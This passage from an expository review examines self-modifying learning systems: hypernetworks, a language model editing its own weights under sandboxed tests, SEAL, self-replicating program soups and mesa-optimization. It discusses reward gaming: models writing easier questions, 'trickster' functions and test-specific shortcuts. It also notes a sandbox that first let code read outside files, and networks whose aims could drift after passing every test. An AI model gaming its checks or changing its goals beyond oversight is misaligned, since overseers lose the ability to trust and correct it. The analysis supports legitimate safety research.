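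The other methods may also have been poorly suited to the test. A mutation rate that decays on a schedule may be close to zero by generation 600, and CMA-ES narrows its search once it has found a good solution. A method that restarts its search whenever scores collapse would be a fairer comparison. Pedersen and colleagues chose the hypernetworks' settings from preliminary experiments without an extensive search, and they describe no tuning of the other methods.

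All methods had a population of 30, so comparing them by generation is reasonable where running the task takes most of the computing time. Judged by total computing time, that comparison probably favours the hypernetworks, because each child requires a pass through the parent's network, which Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge takes much more computation than drawing random numbers. They give no running times. The computation also grows quickly with the size of the policy. If the policy's largest block has 1,024 weights, as in a layer that joins 32 units to 32 others, the same rough count gives a deterministic output layer of about 33,000 weights and a fixed random layer of about a million numbers.

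### Did the mutation rates adapt?

Pedersen and colleagues interpret the changing distances as self-regulation, in which the hypernetworks explore widely after a switch and narrow their search after finding a good solution. However, they report the distances between hypernetworks rather than the mutation rates, and distances can change for other reasons.

On Ant-v5, variation fell sharply after each breakthrough, but this could happen even if mutation rates stayed the same. A hypernetwork far ahead of the rest and its descendants can triple their share of the survivors every generation and fill all 50 places after four. Close relatives have similar weights, so the distances between them are small. The peaks in variation after a switch are better evidence that mutation rates changed, because they came quickly. But part of the rise could come from weaker selection, since unrelated lineages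 survive side by side for a while when all the hypernetworks fail equally. Plotting the mutation rates would settle this.

It is also unclear whether the populations became better at adapting. With only two switches, selection had little chance to favour hypernetworks that cope well with them. A run with dozens of reversals could test whether recovery gets faster each time, an improvement in learning that the 2022 Cartpole experiment could not establish.

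One small experiment shows why it helps to keep several lineages. Agents moved on a grid towards the cell with the highest value, and the values changed halfway through the run. The best agent before the change had no grandchildren. The best agent after it came from a parallel lineage that had already split off. A scheme that kept only the current best would have lost that lineage, though this evidence comes from a single run.

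### What people still set

In some related systems, the network has no part in mutation. In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), for example, each cell of a grid holds its own network, and a fixed rule copies a neighbour's network into a cell and adds bounded random noise to some of the weights. Pedersen and colleagues let the network do much of the mutation itself, but not all of it.

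| Part of the process | What the hypernetwork controls | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | nothing | exact copies, two per survivor |
| Size of the changes | standard deviations and mutation rates for each node | limits on both, the limit on each change, and the constant noise |
| Form of the changes | how much each fixed pattern contributes | the random output layer and an average of zero |
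| Behaviour in the task | all the policy's weights | the architecture of both networks |
| Survival | nothing | the score and the share of survivors, one in three |

Every weight must also stay between −20 and 20. The starting weights are random, as in fitness monotonic execution, so the method never uses gradient descent.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that one hypernetwork could write the weights of several networks with different architectures. Mutations could then change those architectures too and, in the extreme case, the hypernetwork's own. That would move the architecture of both networks from the right-hand column of the table to the middle one. Letting the hypernetworks change the constant noise is less promising, because a lineage that set the noise to zero would stop producing harmful mutations. Hintze's frozen populations suggest that selection would favor such a lineage for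 as long as the task stayed the same.

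## A language model that edits its own weights by reasoning

A hypernetwork that produces its own mutations never receives its score, so it cannot aim a change at a particular weakness. A language model, by contrast, can read its own mistakes and write code. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its weights and its marked answers to maths problems, and asked it to improve its maths without any training. Their preprint, dated 19 November 2026, describes the model as its own optimizer.

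### One editing session

Before a session, the model answers 256 practice problems and grading software marks the answers. The model receives the marked answers and a summary of how many were correct and how many ran out of tokens. In each turn of the session, it can either run Python code that reads or replaces its weights, answer practice problems with or without its current edit, or read its hidden states (the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer). A session takes about three hours and allows 200 code runs and 20 runs of the model itself.

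The Python environment blocks code that computes gradients, uses an optimizer or loads a model. It also blocks edits to the input and output layers, and edits that multiply a whole matrix by one number, which would act like changing the randomness of the model's output.

The model can judge an edit with a paired test, in which the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. Suppose each version answers three problems twice, and the edited version gets one more correct answer on the first problem, the same number on the second and one more on the third. The gains per problem are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.33. The standard error, which measures how far the average tends to stray by chance, is 0.17. A gain of 33 percentage points is therefore weak evidence in a test this small.

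Fan and colleagues supply a helper function that weakens what a matrix W writes along one direction u of the hidden state:

new W = W − α u uᵀ W

If u is (1, 0) and W has rows (2, 4) and (1, 3), then α = 0.05 shrinks the first row to (1.9, 3.8) and leaves the second unchanged. With α = 5 the first row becomes (−8, −16), so the matrix's output along u is four times as large and has the opposite sign.

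In an early session, 80.5% of the model's answers hit a limit of 4,096 tokens, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it had trouble stopping. It first edited layers 56 and 48, where its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers differed most, but these edits did harm in most of its tests. At layer 8, it then measured the direction between 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and removed 5% of it. The model submitted this edit after it did better in three tests. On 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. A gain that large would occur by chance about four times in a hundred.

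### Eight sessions with a reserved check

Fan and colleagues then set aside 300 practice problems that the model could not read during a session. When the model settled on an edit, their software tested the edit once on 256 of these problems and reported the result, and the model replied SUBMIT or WITHDRAW. They ran eight such sessions, differing only in random seed. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, on the reserved problems and the 490 unseen ones.

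| Session | What the model edited | Decision | Reserved check | Unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | submitted | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | One direction reversed in the output of layer 63 | submitted | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 3, 4, 7 | No edit kept | withdrew | none | none |
| 5 | Decay rate in layer 62 | withdrew | +0.2 | not tested |
| 6 | Decay rate in 9 layers | withdrew | +0.2 | not tested |
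| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | submitted | +2.5 | +6.6 |

The gain in session 1 is within the noise, but the gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be due to chance. For session 8, for example, 439 answers were right only with the edit and 182 were right only without it.

The reserved check predicted the size of gains poorly. Sessions 1 and 8 scored the same on it, yet one edit was nearly worthless and the other was the best. This may be partly because the check cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, while the final test allowed 16,384.

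Fan and colleagues ran four other sessions of the 27B model on itself, not counting one they stopped early. One of the four produced the 1.1-point gain, and the other three submitted nothing. In all, two of twelve sessions produced a clear gain, and most left the model unchanged. Many of the edits the model tried were harmful, but testing kept any session from making it clearly worse.

### Faster forgetting in 48 layers

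The model has 64 layers, and 48 of them are a gated version of the delta-rule layers from 2021, whose fast weights change and decay as the model reads. The edit in session 8 added 0.5 to the time-step bias in each of these 48 layers, which makes this memory decay faster, according to the model's own explanation. The time-step bias is a meta-parameter because it governs how the fast weights change, so the edit slightly changed the rule by which the model learns while reading.

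The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1% with the edit. That 7.5-point drop is close to the 6.6-point gain in accuracy, so the edit probably helped the model finish its answers more than it helped it reason. In one of the paper's examples, the unedited model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it hit the token limit, while the edited model answered correctly.

Only 5.6% of the unedited model's answers ended in such loops, about a sixth of those that ran out of tokens. Many of the other answers that ran out might have finished under a higher limit. Fan and colleagues report no test above 16,384 tokens, so some of the gain may be specific to that limit. Finishing sooner still saves money for anyone who pays per token.

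### Repairing a damaged copy

In a second experiment, the 27B model worked on a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues had overwritten eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers spread 200 times as widely as the matrix's own weights. They told the model only that some values were corrupted, not where or how. The damaged copy solved none of 200 unseen problems, while the undamaged model solved 58.5%.

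After several wrong guesses, the model computed the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight in each output matrix. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in any other. The model then capped the weights of that matrix at 15 times the median, and did the same in 19 other matrices that it wrongly suspected. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%. When Fan and colleagues capped only the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the 19 needless changes lowered accuracy by 22 points.

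The repaired rows do not resemble the originals and are still about ten times as large overall, but the cap reduced the noise enough for the rest of the network to work. The repair also carried over to six sets of image problems, raising accuracy from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

Fan and colleagues compare the repair to an injured animal recovering, but the undamaged model did all the reasoning. The fault was also easy to find for anyone who thought of the right statistic. That is partly a limit of the test, because noise of this kind that is strong enough to break the model is also strong enough to stand out. Noise of 20 and 60 times the normal spread hardly affected accuracy.

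### What the smaller models did

Fan and colleagues ran the same two experiments on the 2B, 4B and 9B models of the same family. The table shows what each did with its own weights. None repaired its damaged copy, which stayed at 0%.

| Model | Its own weights |
|---|---|
| 2B | Nine in ten of its code runs failed; it made no edit |
| 4B | Solved nothing with its edits in 17 tests, against 40–50% without; withdrew them all at the end |
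| 9B | Submitted random noise in its last layers; accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0% |

The 2B model once wrote that it was a text model without actual neural network weights. During its repair session, the 9B model printed the spread of every matrix. The damaged matrix had a spread about eight times as large as any other, but the model did not comment on this.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to rewrite oneself emerges with scale. The repair results support this better than the self-improvement results, because models of every size attempted the repair under the same rules. When working on its own weights, the 27B model also submitted nothing in the one session that used the smaller models' settings. Its gains came in later sessions with a shorter token limit, which reduced the compute needed for each test, and the two large gains came in sessions that also had the reserved check.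 The smaller models never got those conditions. Each small model also had only one full session per task, and the 27B model's twelve sessions show how much the outcome can vary.

### Does an edited model edit better?

Fan and colleagues plot the accuracy of the model in use after each of the eight sessions. It never falls, rising from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and then 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the rise doesn't show the model building on its own improvements. The reserved check compared each edit with the original model, not with the version in use. If session 8 had come before session 2, the accuracy of the model in use would have reached 63.8% and then dropped to 61.3%. Three unrelated gains would arrive in ascending order by chance one time in six.

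During a session, the model wrote all its replies with its original weights, and the edit affected only the copies it tested. The experiment therefore shows a model improving its weights, but it cannot show whether the improved model is better at making improvements. Fan and colleagues list further rounds, in which the edited model runs the next session, as future work.

*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, read statistics and samples of its own weights and propose an edit to them. A fixed program keeps the edit only if the edited model solves more practice questions on two batches combined and no fewer on either one. The edited model then proposes the next edit.

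The best runs, out of 12 or 24, raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 11.8% to 62.2%, and on the harder MATH500 from 7.0% to 32.2%. Runs that Ling and colleagues had marked in advance for testing gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH500. One successful edit changed only 16 numbers, which set how quickly the first layer forgets.

As a control, Ling and colleagues froze the editor, so that the original model wrote every proposal and only the version that solved the problems changed. This did about as well as letting the editor change too. When they let the best models continue for eight more rounds on MATH problems, the kept edits did not, on average, change accuracy on separate validation questions. They conclude that the model does not become a better editor.

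The frozen-editor control is the right test, but a 0.8B model may be too weak an editor for the result to be good evidence about a 27B one. The 0.8B model's proposals were invalid 69% of the time. When the list of weights followed the order of the layers, 62% of its valid edits were to the first layer, compared with 2.9% when the list was shuffled. It justified one edit with the sentence "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from a practice answer.

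A similar control for the 27B model would be practical, since a session takes a few hours on one GPU. It would be better to give the original and edited models the same set of damaged copies and count the repairs each makes than to compare how much each improves itself, because the edited model has already fixed its easiest fault. Session 8's edit could help a little on this test, since the model also has to finish its replies within a limit when it is editing.

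### Search and understanding

Ling and colleagues also replaced the editor with a random sampler and kept everything else the same. On GSM8K, the best randomly edited model scored 32.8%, and the best self-edited model in the same set-up scored 31.9%. On MATH500, random search found no improvement with the same budget, while self-editing reached 17.3%. So the model's proposals were somewhat better than random ones, but much of the improvement came from the fixed program that tested them.

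Random edits can help because the 0.8B model gets stuck repeating itself and fails to finish about 90% of its answers. Almost anything that breaks the repetition therefore raises its score. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) compares an earlier edit to the same model, written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with ordinary gradient training of a few chosen weights. Training 1,398 weights for a few minutes raised MATH-500 accuracy from 15.4% to about 43% with a limit of 4,096 tokens. But the unedited model already scores 41.0% with its thinking mode switched off, so the gradient edit mainly recovered accuracy that the model loses in thinking mode.

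Astra's edit scored 52.1% at a limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with 45.7% for the gradient edit. Adding a larger gradient edit at half strength to Astra's edit raised the score to 62.2%. A model that reasons about its weights may therefore find something that gradients miss, at least when the gradient edit is small.

The 27B sessions lack both kinds of control. Session 8's edit adds one number to the same parameter in every linear-attention layer, so it could fairly be compared with a blind search over a few such parameters and values, or with a short gradient-trained edit. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. The 27B model's sessions suggest both search and understanding. The model measured its hidden states and revised its guesses, but its first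 guesses were usually wrong, and it relied on tests to choose which to keep.

The evidence from stronger models is mixed. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested frontier models on 42 tasks of reading and writing weights. The models could read small networks and write working control policies without running them, but they could not yet patch language models. This seems at odds with a 27B model having patched itself, though the tasks and tools may differ a great deal. Nobody seems to have replicated the 27B sessions yet.

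### Who sets and marks the problems

Fan and colleagues took the practice problems from DeepScaleR, a public collection of maths problems with reference answers. Software compared the model's final answers with these, and an answer unfinished at the token limit counted as wrong. The researchers set aside the 300 check problems, chose the 490 unseen problems and the statistical test in advance, and wrote the instructions. The instructions called for an edit that clearly reduced the observed failure without lowering accuracy, or no edit if none did. They also ruled out edits that make the model stop thinking early regardless of the problem.

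The model chose what to change, which practice problems to test on, and whether to submit. Deciding whether to submit gave it a part in selection that the self-modifying matrices and the hypernetworks did not have. It could not alter the marking or the reserved problems. In the first set-up, the code could read files outside its folder, so Fan and colleagues checked all 573 code runs in the sessions they analysed from that set-up and found that none had opened a weight file or an unseen problem. They sealed the environment for the later eight sessions.

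### Writing the training data instead

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had already let a language model influence its own weights less directly. In their SEAL method, the model writes a "self-edit" consisting of training data and sometimes training settings, and ordinary gradient descent then fine-tunes the model on it. SEAL relies on an external optimizer in both of its loops. *Towards Self-Editing Models*, an undated post on Pari's website, gives the longer-term aim as models that can change themselves without relying solely on an external optimizer.

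In the main experiment, the model reads a short passage and lists facts that follow from it. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list, and the copy then answers questions without seeing the passage. The outer loop is reinforcement learning. In each round the model writes five lists for each of 50 passages, and Zweiger and colleagues keep the list whose copy answered best and fine-tune the model to write more lists like it. The Evolution Transformer learned in a similar way, by imitating its best altered copy.

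The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly after different kinds of fine-tuning on either one passage at a time or 200 together.

| Fine-tuned on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and its own lists, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
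| Passage and its own lists, after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Writing its own material helped the model even before the outer loop trained it to do so. Reinforcement learning then added 7.3 points on single passages and 2.8 points on 200 passages. The lead over GPT-4.1 on single passages is only 0.7 points, which is too small to mean much.

In a second experiment, Llama-3.2-1B set its own meta-parameters. Given a few examples of a visual puzzle, it chose the learning rate, the number of training passes, and how to vary the examples, for instance by rotating or flipping them. Its choices led to a correct answer 20% of the time before reinforcement learning and 72.5% after (29 of 40 attempts, five at each of eight test puzzles). The best settings designed by people solved every puzzle, but Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that such settings could solve.

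In SEAL, a reinforcement-learning algorithm designed by people trains the model to write better updates to itself. The algorithm starts each round from the model as it was before the self-edits and uses the fine-tuned copies only to score those edits. In the 27B sessions, the model's own code changes its weights, but its skill at writing such changes stays the same.

Zweiger and colleagues report that scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so scoring the 250 in a round one after another would take two to three hours. As self-edits accumulated over a stream of passages, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. HOPE's slower memories are meant to prevent this same forgetting.

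SEAL also needs a set of questions and answers for every passage, so it cannot train on ordinary unlabelled text. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions itself while it can still see the passage. That would save a lot of human work, but the model could then raise its reward by writing easier questions.

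## What decides which self-changes survive

A model that wrote itself easier questions would control both its edits and the standard that determines which of them survive. The table shows how close each system comes to this.

| System | What proposes changes | Where it starts | What decides which changes stay | Can the system alter that standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential matrix (1993, 2022) | its own weights | weights from gradient descent | task loss in training, nothing afterwards | no |
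| HOPE and VisionHOPE | the memories in each layer | memories from gradient descent | task loss in training, nothing afterwards for the self-modifying memories | no |
| Success-story algorithm | the learner's own actions | a policy that people set | reward per step since each change | no, but it can delay the test |
| Gödel machine | its proof searcher | software and axioms that people wrote | a proof of higher utility | yes, if the present utility function favours the switch |
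| Fitness monotonic execution | the network's own weights | random weights | average reward, which sets running time | no |
| Toy population | random noise and the genome's own higher-order numbers | numbers that the experimenters set | rank by fitness | no |
| Learned optimizers of 2021 | other optimizers in the population | random weights | loss on a set of tasks | no |
| Hypernetworks | the parent network, plus constant noise | random weights | task score, with one in three surviving | no |
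| 27B language model | the model, by writing code | weights from ordinary training | the model, after tests that software marks | in part: it can reject an edit but not change the marking |

People wrote the original standard in every row, although the system proposes most of the changes. The systems in the first two rows have no check after training, so a harmful change can stay until the weights reset for the next game or image.

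### Does a target need an update rule?

These systems may seem to have no target, because no human-written rule determines each change to the weights. Kirsch and Schmidhuber come close to this view when they say that optimizers usually define how solutions change in response to feedback, whereas their networks generate the changes themselves. They are unsure, however, whether to call their own scheme a meta-optimizer.

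Their two-armed bandit is a good test of this view. When they replaced the self-changes with random noise and kept the score, selection still found a network that always chose the rewarded lever. If they had kept the self-changes and rewarded the other lever instead, selection would have found a network that always chose that one, because random networks are as likely to favour one lever as the other. On harder tasks the source of the changes affects how fast the system improves, as it did on Cartpole, but the score still determines the direction of improvement.

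The target has less influence on the weights than in gradient descent, because selection uses it only to choose between whole versions of the network. Choosing one of four copies provides at most two bits of information. Fitness monotonic execution stores at most 10,000 networks, so each choice of which to run next provides at most about 13 bits. All other information in the next version's weights has to come from the network, its random actions and what it observes.

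### Shuffling the scores

If the target is now in the selection step, randomly shuffling the scores among the versions after every round should stop the improvement. The worst version would then be as likely as the best to rank first, though the versions would still change themselves exactly as before.

The one-weight network has a loss of 4 × (w − 4)², which is 36 at the starting weight of 1. Hill climbing again makes four copies per round, adding noise of standard deviation 0.3 to the weight. With true scores, the weight gets close to 4 in about ten rounds. With shuffled scores, the surviving copy is a random one of the four, so the average weight stays at 1 while the spread around it grows. The expected loss then rises by 4 × 0.3², or 0.36, per round and reaches 72, twice the starting value, after 100 rounds.

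The random-drift version of Numeric Fitness World, in which the scatter of the children showed no trend, was much the same experiment with one more level. In the self-referential genomes of Lu and colleagues, self-reference makes the numbers change quickly, and selection makes them go up. With shuffled scores the doubling would continue, but if the starting numbers are symmetric around zero, the numbers would go down in as many lineages as they went up.

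To remove all the information the score provides, we have to shuffle it everywhere it enters. If we shuffled only the comparisons in the 2021 population of learned optimizers, the optimizers would probably still improve, because the middle layer would still estimate slopes from the loss. The trained self-referential matrix can learn new image classes without a score, because gradient descent has already shaped its initial weights. If we shuffled the labels in the training loss, its accuracy on five classes should stay near the 20% of random guessing.

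The effect of shuffled marks on the 27B language model is harder to predict. The model could still count how many of its answers ran out of tokens, and it presumably learned in ordinary training that unfinished answers are bad. Its best edit seems to have worked mostly by helping it finish, so a good part of that gain might survive. But it would have no reliable way to detect edits that produced finished but wrong answers. Any remaining improvement would come from a standard the model had learned earlier, in training that people designed.

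### Programs that copy themselves

Shuffling the scores removes selection only if nothing else affects survival. Hintze's tiny language models had to write the program that copied them, so a model with a broken program left no descendants, whatever its score in the game. This suggests that selection could work without any explicit score.

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, built such a system. It holds 131,072 programs, which they call a soup. Each program is a string of 64 random bytes in a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so a random program has two or three on average. The instructions move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and mark the ends of a loop. The program and its data share one string, so a running program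 can rewrite itself. An interaction has three steps:

1. Pick two programs at random and join them end to end.
2. Run the joined string from its first byte until it stops or has read 8,192 characters.
3. Cut the string in half and return both halves to the soup.

If the first program copies its own bytes over the second, two copies return to the soup. Nothing rewards the copying, but each copy can now overwrite another program in the same way. In one example, a loop copies one byte at a time while one pointer moves left and the other moves right. This writes the program backwards, which works because the program reads the same in both directions.

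Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compressed the soup to detect takeovers by self-replicators, since a soup full of copies compresses much better than random bytes. Self-replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of interaction. Only three of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 epochs, compared with 22% of runs of that length that started with one hand-written replicator, so replicators can rarely have been there from the start. In most experiments a small share of the bytes mutated at random, but takeovers were about as common without mutation. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

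A follow-up, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), weakens this conclusion. Compression only reveals replicators that have already spread, so they used a detector that runs a program repeatedly against random strings and checks whether its copies still work. They then counted how many programs they had to test to find the first replicator.

| Source of the programs | Programs tested, on average |
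|---|---|
| Programs running on one another | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction is about six times as fast as plain random sampling, but random sampling is much faster than interaction once people adjust the mix of bytes. The value 64, which was added with knowledge of what a replicator needs, helps because the two halves of the joined string start 64 places apart, so it can set the pointers to matching positions.

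A replicator that appears by random sampling cannot spread, because each program changes separately. Knierim and colleagues also ran the soup while blocking interactions that joined too many previously copied pieces. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over. So interaction matters less for producing replicators than for letting them multiply, and selection in this system amounts to that multiplication.

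### What the designers of the soup chose

The soup has no score, but its designers chose the language, the program length, the limit on running time, the random pairing and the fixed amount of space. The choice of language alone can determine whether replicators arise. None arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. When they put a replicator in the soup, it often took over quickly. In a variant of the language Forth, which has a one-byte program that copies itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs.

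Smaller design choices also affect which replicators take over. In a version with one long string instead of separate programs, simple replicators without loops took over when both pointers started at the same place. Looping replicators arose only when the designers started the pointers about a dozen places apart.

These choices affect which programs can survive, but nobody calculates fitness in the soup. We can only see afterwards which programs left the most copies. The programs also change what survival requires, because they are part of each other's environment. In soups that run code for the Z80, an old microprocessor, several kinds of replicator coexisted until sturdier ones replaced them. Programs still cannot change how the system pairs them or cuts the strings.

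So selection does not need a stated score. But the programs in the soup got better at copying, which has no use outside the soup. To get programs that also do arithmetic, we have to reintroduce a target.

### Bringing a target back

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) split 524,288 Z80 programs across 32 separate grids and gave each grid its own polynomial to compute. A program that gives the right answer for three inputs is always allowed to interact, unless an optional penalty for running slowly applies. A program that fails is allowed to interact with a probability of 0.3. Passing the test doesn't copy a program, so copies of a program that can replicate itself will eventually overwrite one that solves its task but can't.

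The first replicators to spread used all 32 of their bytes for copying, which left no room for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks fell as they took over. Later replicators used an instruction called LDIR, which copies a whole block of memory and takes up only a few bytes. The number of solved tasks then recovered and grew. Copying took priority over the task when the two needed the same space. This makes sense, because passing the test multiplies a program's chance of interacting by at most 3.3, which doesn't help a program that leaves no copies.

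Cicala and colleagues also removed the link between the task and the chance of interacting, which comes close to shuffling the scores. The compact replicators still took over because mutations damage them less often, but they did so more slowly. When LDIR and its close relatives were deleted from the language, a different compact replicator evolved, which copied one byte at a time in a loop. It reliably replaced the bulky replicators when the task was present, but without the task the replacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs. These results are averages over 100 runs, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. Some improvements therefore survive without a score, but they are improvements in copying.

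People can also put the test inside the soup. Vimal, Mathis and colleagues did this in *Prebiotic Functional Programs* (2025) using AlChemy, a system whose programs are mathematical functions that take one another as inputs. They added functions called amplifiers, each containing a small test, such as whether a function returns 5 when given 2 and 3. An amplifier returns extra copies of any function that passes. If the function fails, the amplifier returns itself, which keeps the test in the soup.

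Vimal and colleagues accurately describe this as selection without an external fitness function, but the test still reflects what they wanted. The soup has little chance to rewrite it because amplifiers are so large that most attempts to use one as an input run out of computing steps and fail. Putting the test inside the system also doesn't stop functions from passing it without doing the intended job. Vimal and colleagues call such functions "tricksters" and warn that they can dominate if each success produces many copies. For example, a function that always returns 5 would pass the test above without doing any addition.

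### Surviving what nobody foresaw

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that doing without a stated score can be a strength. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks we can assign probabilities to from uncertainty we can't measure. Machine learning usually deals with risk. People train one policy on the problems they can foresee, then release it into a world that keeps changing. Evolution instead keeps many different lineages going, and those that fail when something unexpected happens die out.

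Lehman and colleagues' main example is the zebra mussel, which reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. Although it had never lived there, it spread rapidly and outcompeted native species. By contrast, they think it far too ambitious to expect a self-driving car trained only in the United States to drive in Britain.

Fitness monotonic execution scores a self-modifying network only on the steps it has already run, so a self-change that does harm a million steps later doesn't lower the score until then. If selection is based on survival with no fixed time horizon, that harm eventually affects which networks survive. This works only if several lineages survive side by side, as the theorems on selection also suggest.

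The argument has two weaknesses. Zebra mussels are poor evidence of how often a species copes with a new environment, because a process that removes every failure leaves only successes to observe. Lehman and colleagues assume here that a solution that has lasted a long time is likely to last longer, which is plausible but far from guaranteed. The method also achieves its robustness by letting lineages go extinct, which is acceptable in a simulation but much less so in a system that people depend on.

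*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that open-ended search can produce new objectives as well as new solutions, whereas optimizing for fitness works best when the objective is already clear. In the soup, new objectives would be new ways to get copied, but no program could change the rule that programs without copies disappear. People did not choose that rule to measure anything they value, so they have little reason to expect useful results from it.

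### The aim a system ends up with

The standard that selects a system can differ from the aim the system pursues. Evolution favored animals that left more descendants, and a taste for sugar helped because sugar provides energy. The taste persists even without that benefit, so people enjoy sweeteners that provide almost no energy.

The usual terms for this difference come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper considers a trained network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches for options that do well by some internal criterion, called the mesa-objective. The base objective is what training rewards. Training selects for behaviour, so it can keep any mesa-objective that leads to good behaviour on the training examples, even one that would lead to bad behaviour elsewhere.

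The Z80 soup has a simple version of this gap. In one experiment, Cicala and colleagues reduced a program's chance of interacting for every step it used in the arithmetic test. Programs evolved that took a shorter path in the test than in interactions. This satisfied the rule as written, and Cicala and colleagues count it as a sophisticated adaptation. But someone who wanted programs that use few steps everywhere would have learned little from the test. These programs hardly have aims, so the example shows only how a score can select for behaviour that is specific to the test.

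Irie and colleagues, drawing on Hubinger and colleagues, warn that a network's changes to itself may not preserve its original objective. In an ordinary network, any mismatch with that objective is already present when training ends, and testers at least examine the weights that people will use. A self-modifying network, however, can change its weights after passing every test.

The matrix with four weights shows how this can happen. Suppose training taught it to output 0.2 for the input 1 but scored only its first answer. If the same input keeps arriving, it outputs 0.2, then 0.15, 0.129 and 0.116, because every self-change shrinks the output weight. Gradient descent didn't prevent this because the later answers didn't affect the loss. Scoring the first four answers would penalize errors in those answers, but not in later ones.

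This example shows a loss of skill, which is fairly easy to notice. A change of aim would be harder to detect, because the network would keep its skill but use it for something else.

Irie and colleagues did not test whether either happens in the long run, and none of the other experiments on self-referential networks described above tested it directly. The closest evidence concerns skill. In the ProcGen games, the matrix's self-changes stayed useful beyond the 50 steps that gradient descent could follow. The learning rates it set for itself also stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, out of a possible range of 0 to 1, so the strength of its updates did not grow out of control. But every game began with a reset, and researchers cannot tell two aims apart by game score if both lead to the same score.

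Some of the other designs would catch a loss of skill. The success-story algorithm would undo changes that were followed by a drop in reward, and fitness monotonic execution would give the worse version less running time. Neither would respond if the system's aim changed but it still earned as much reward. The Gödel machine has the strongest protection because its proof must cover everything a rewrite leads to, but nobody knows how to find such proofs.

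A direct test would need a game with two goals that always coincide in training, such as a coin that always lies next to a door. The trained matrix would play without a reset for many times the length of a normal game. The experimenters would separate the coin from the door at different points in the run and record which one the matrix went to. If it went to the coin early and the door later, its goal would have changed while its skill remained. If it reached neither, it would have lost the skill. A DeltaNet trained the same way could serve as a control, because its rule for changing its fast weights stays fixed. The code for the 2022 matrix is public, so the main work would be designing the game.
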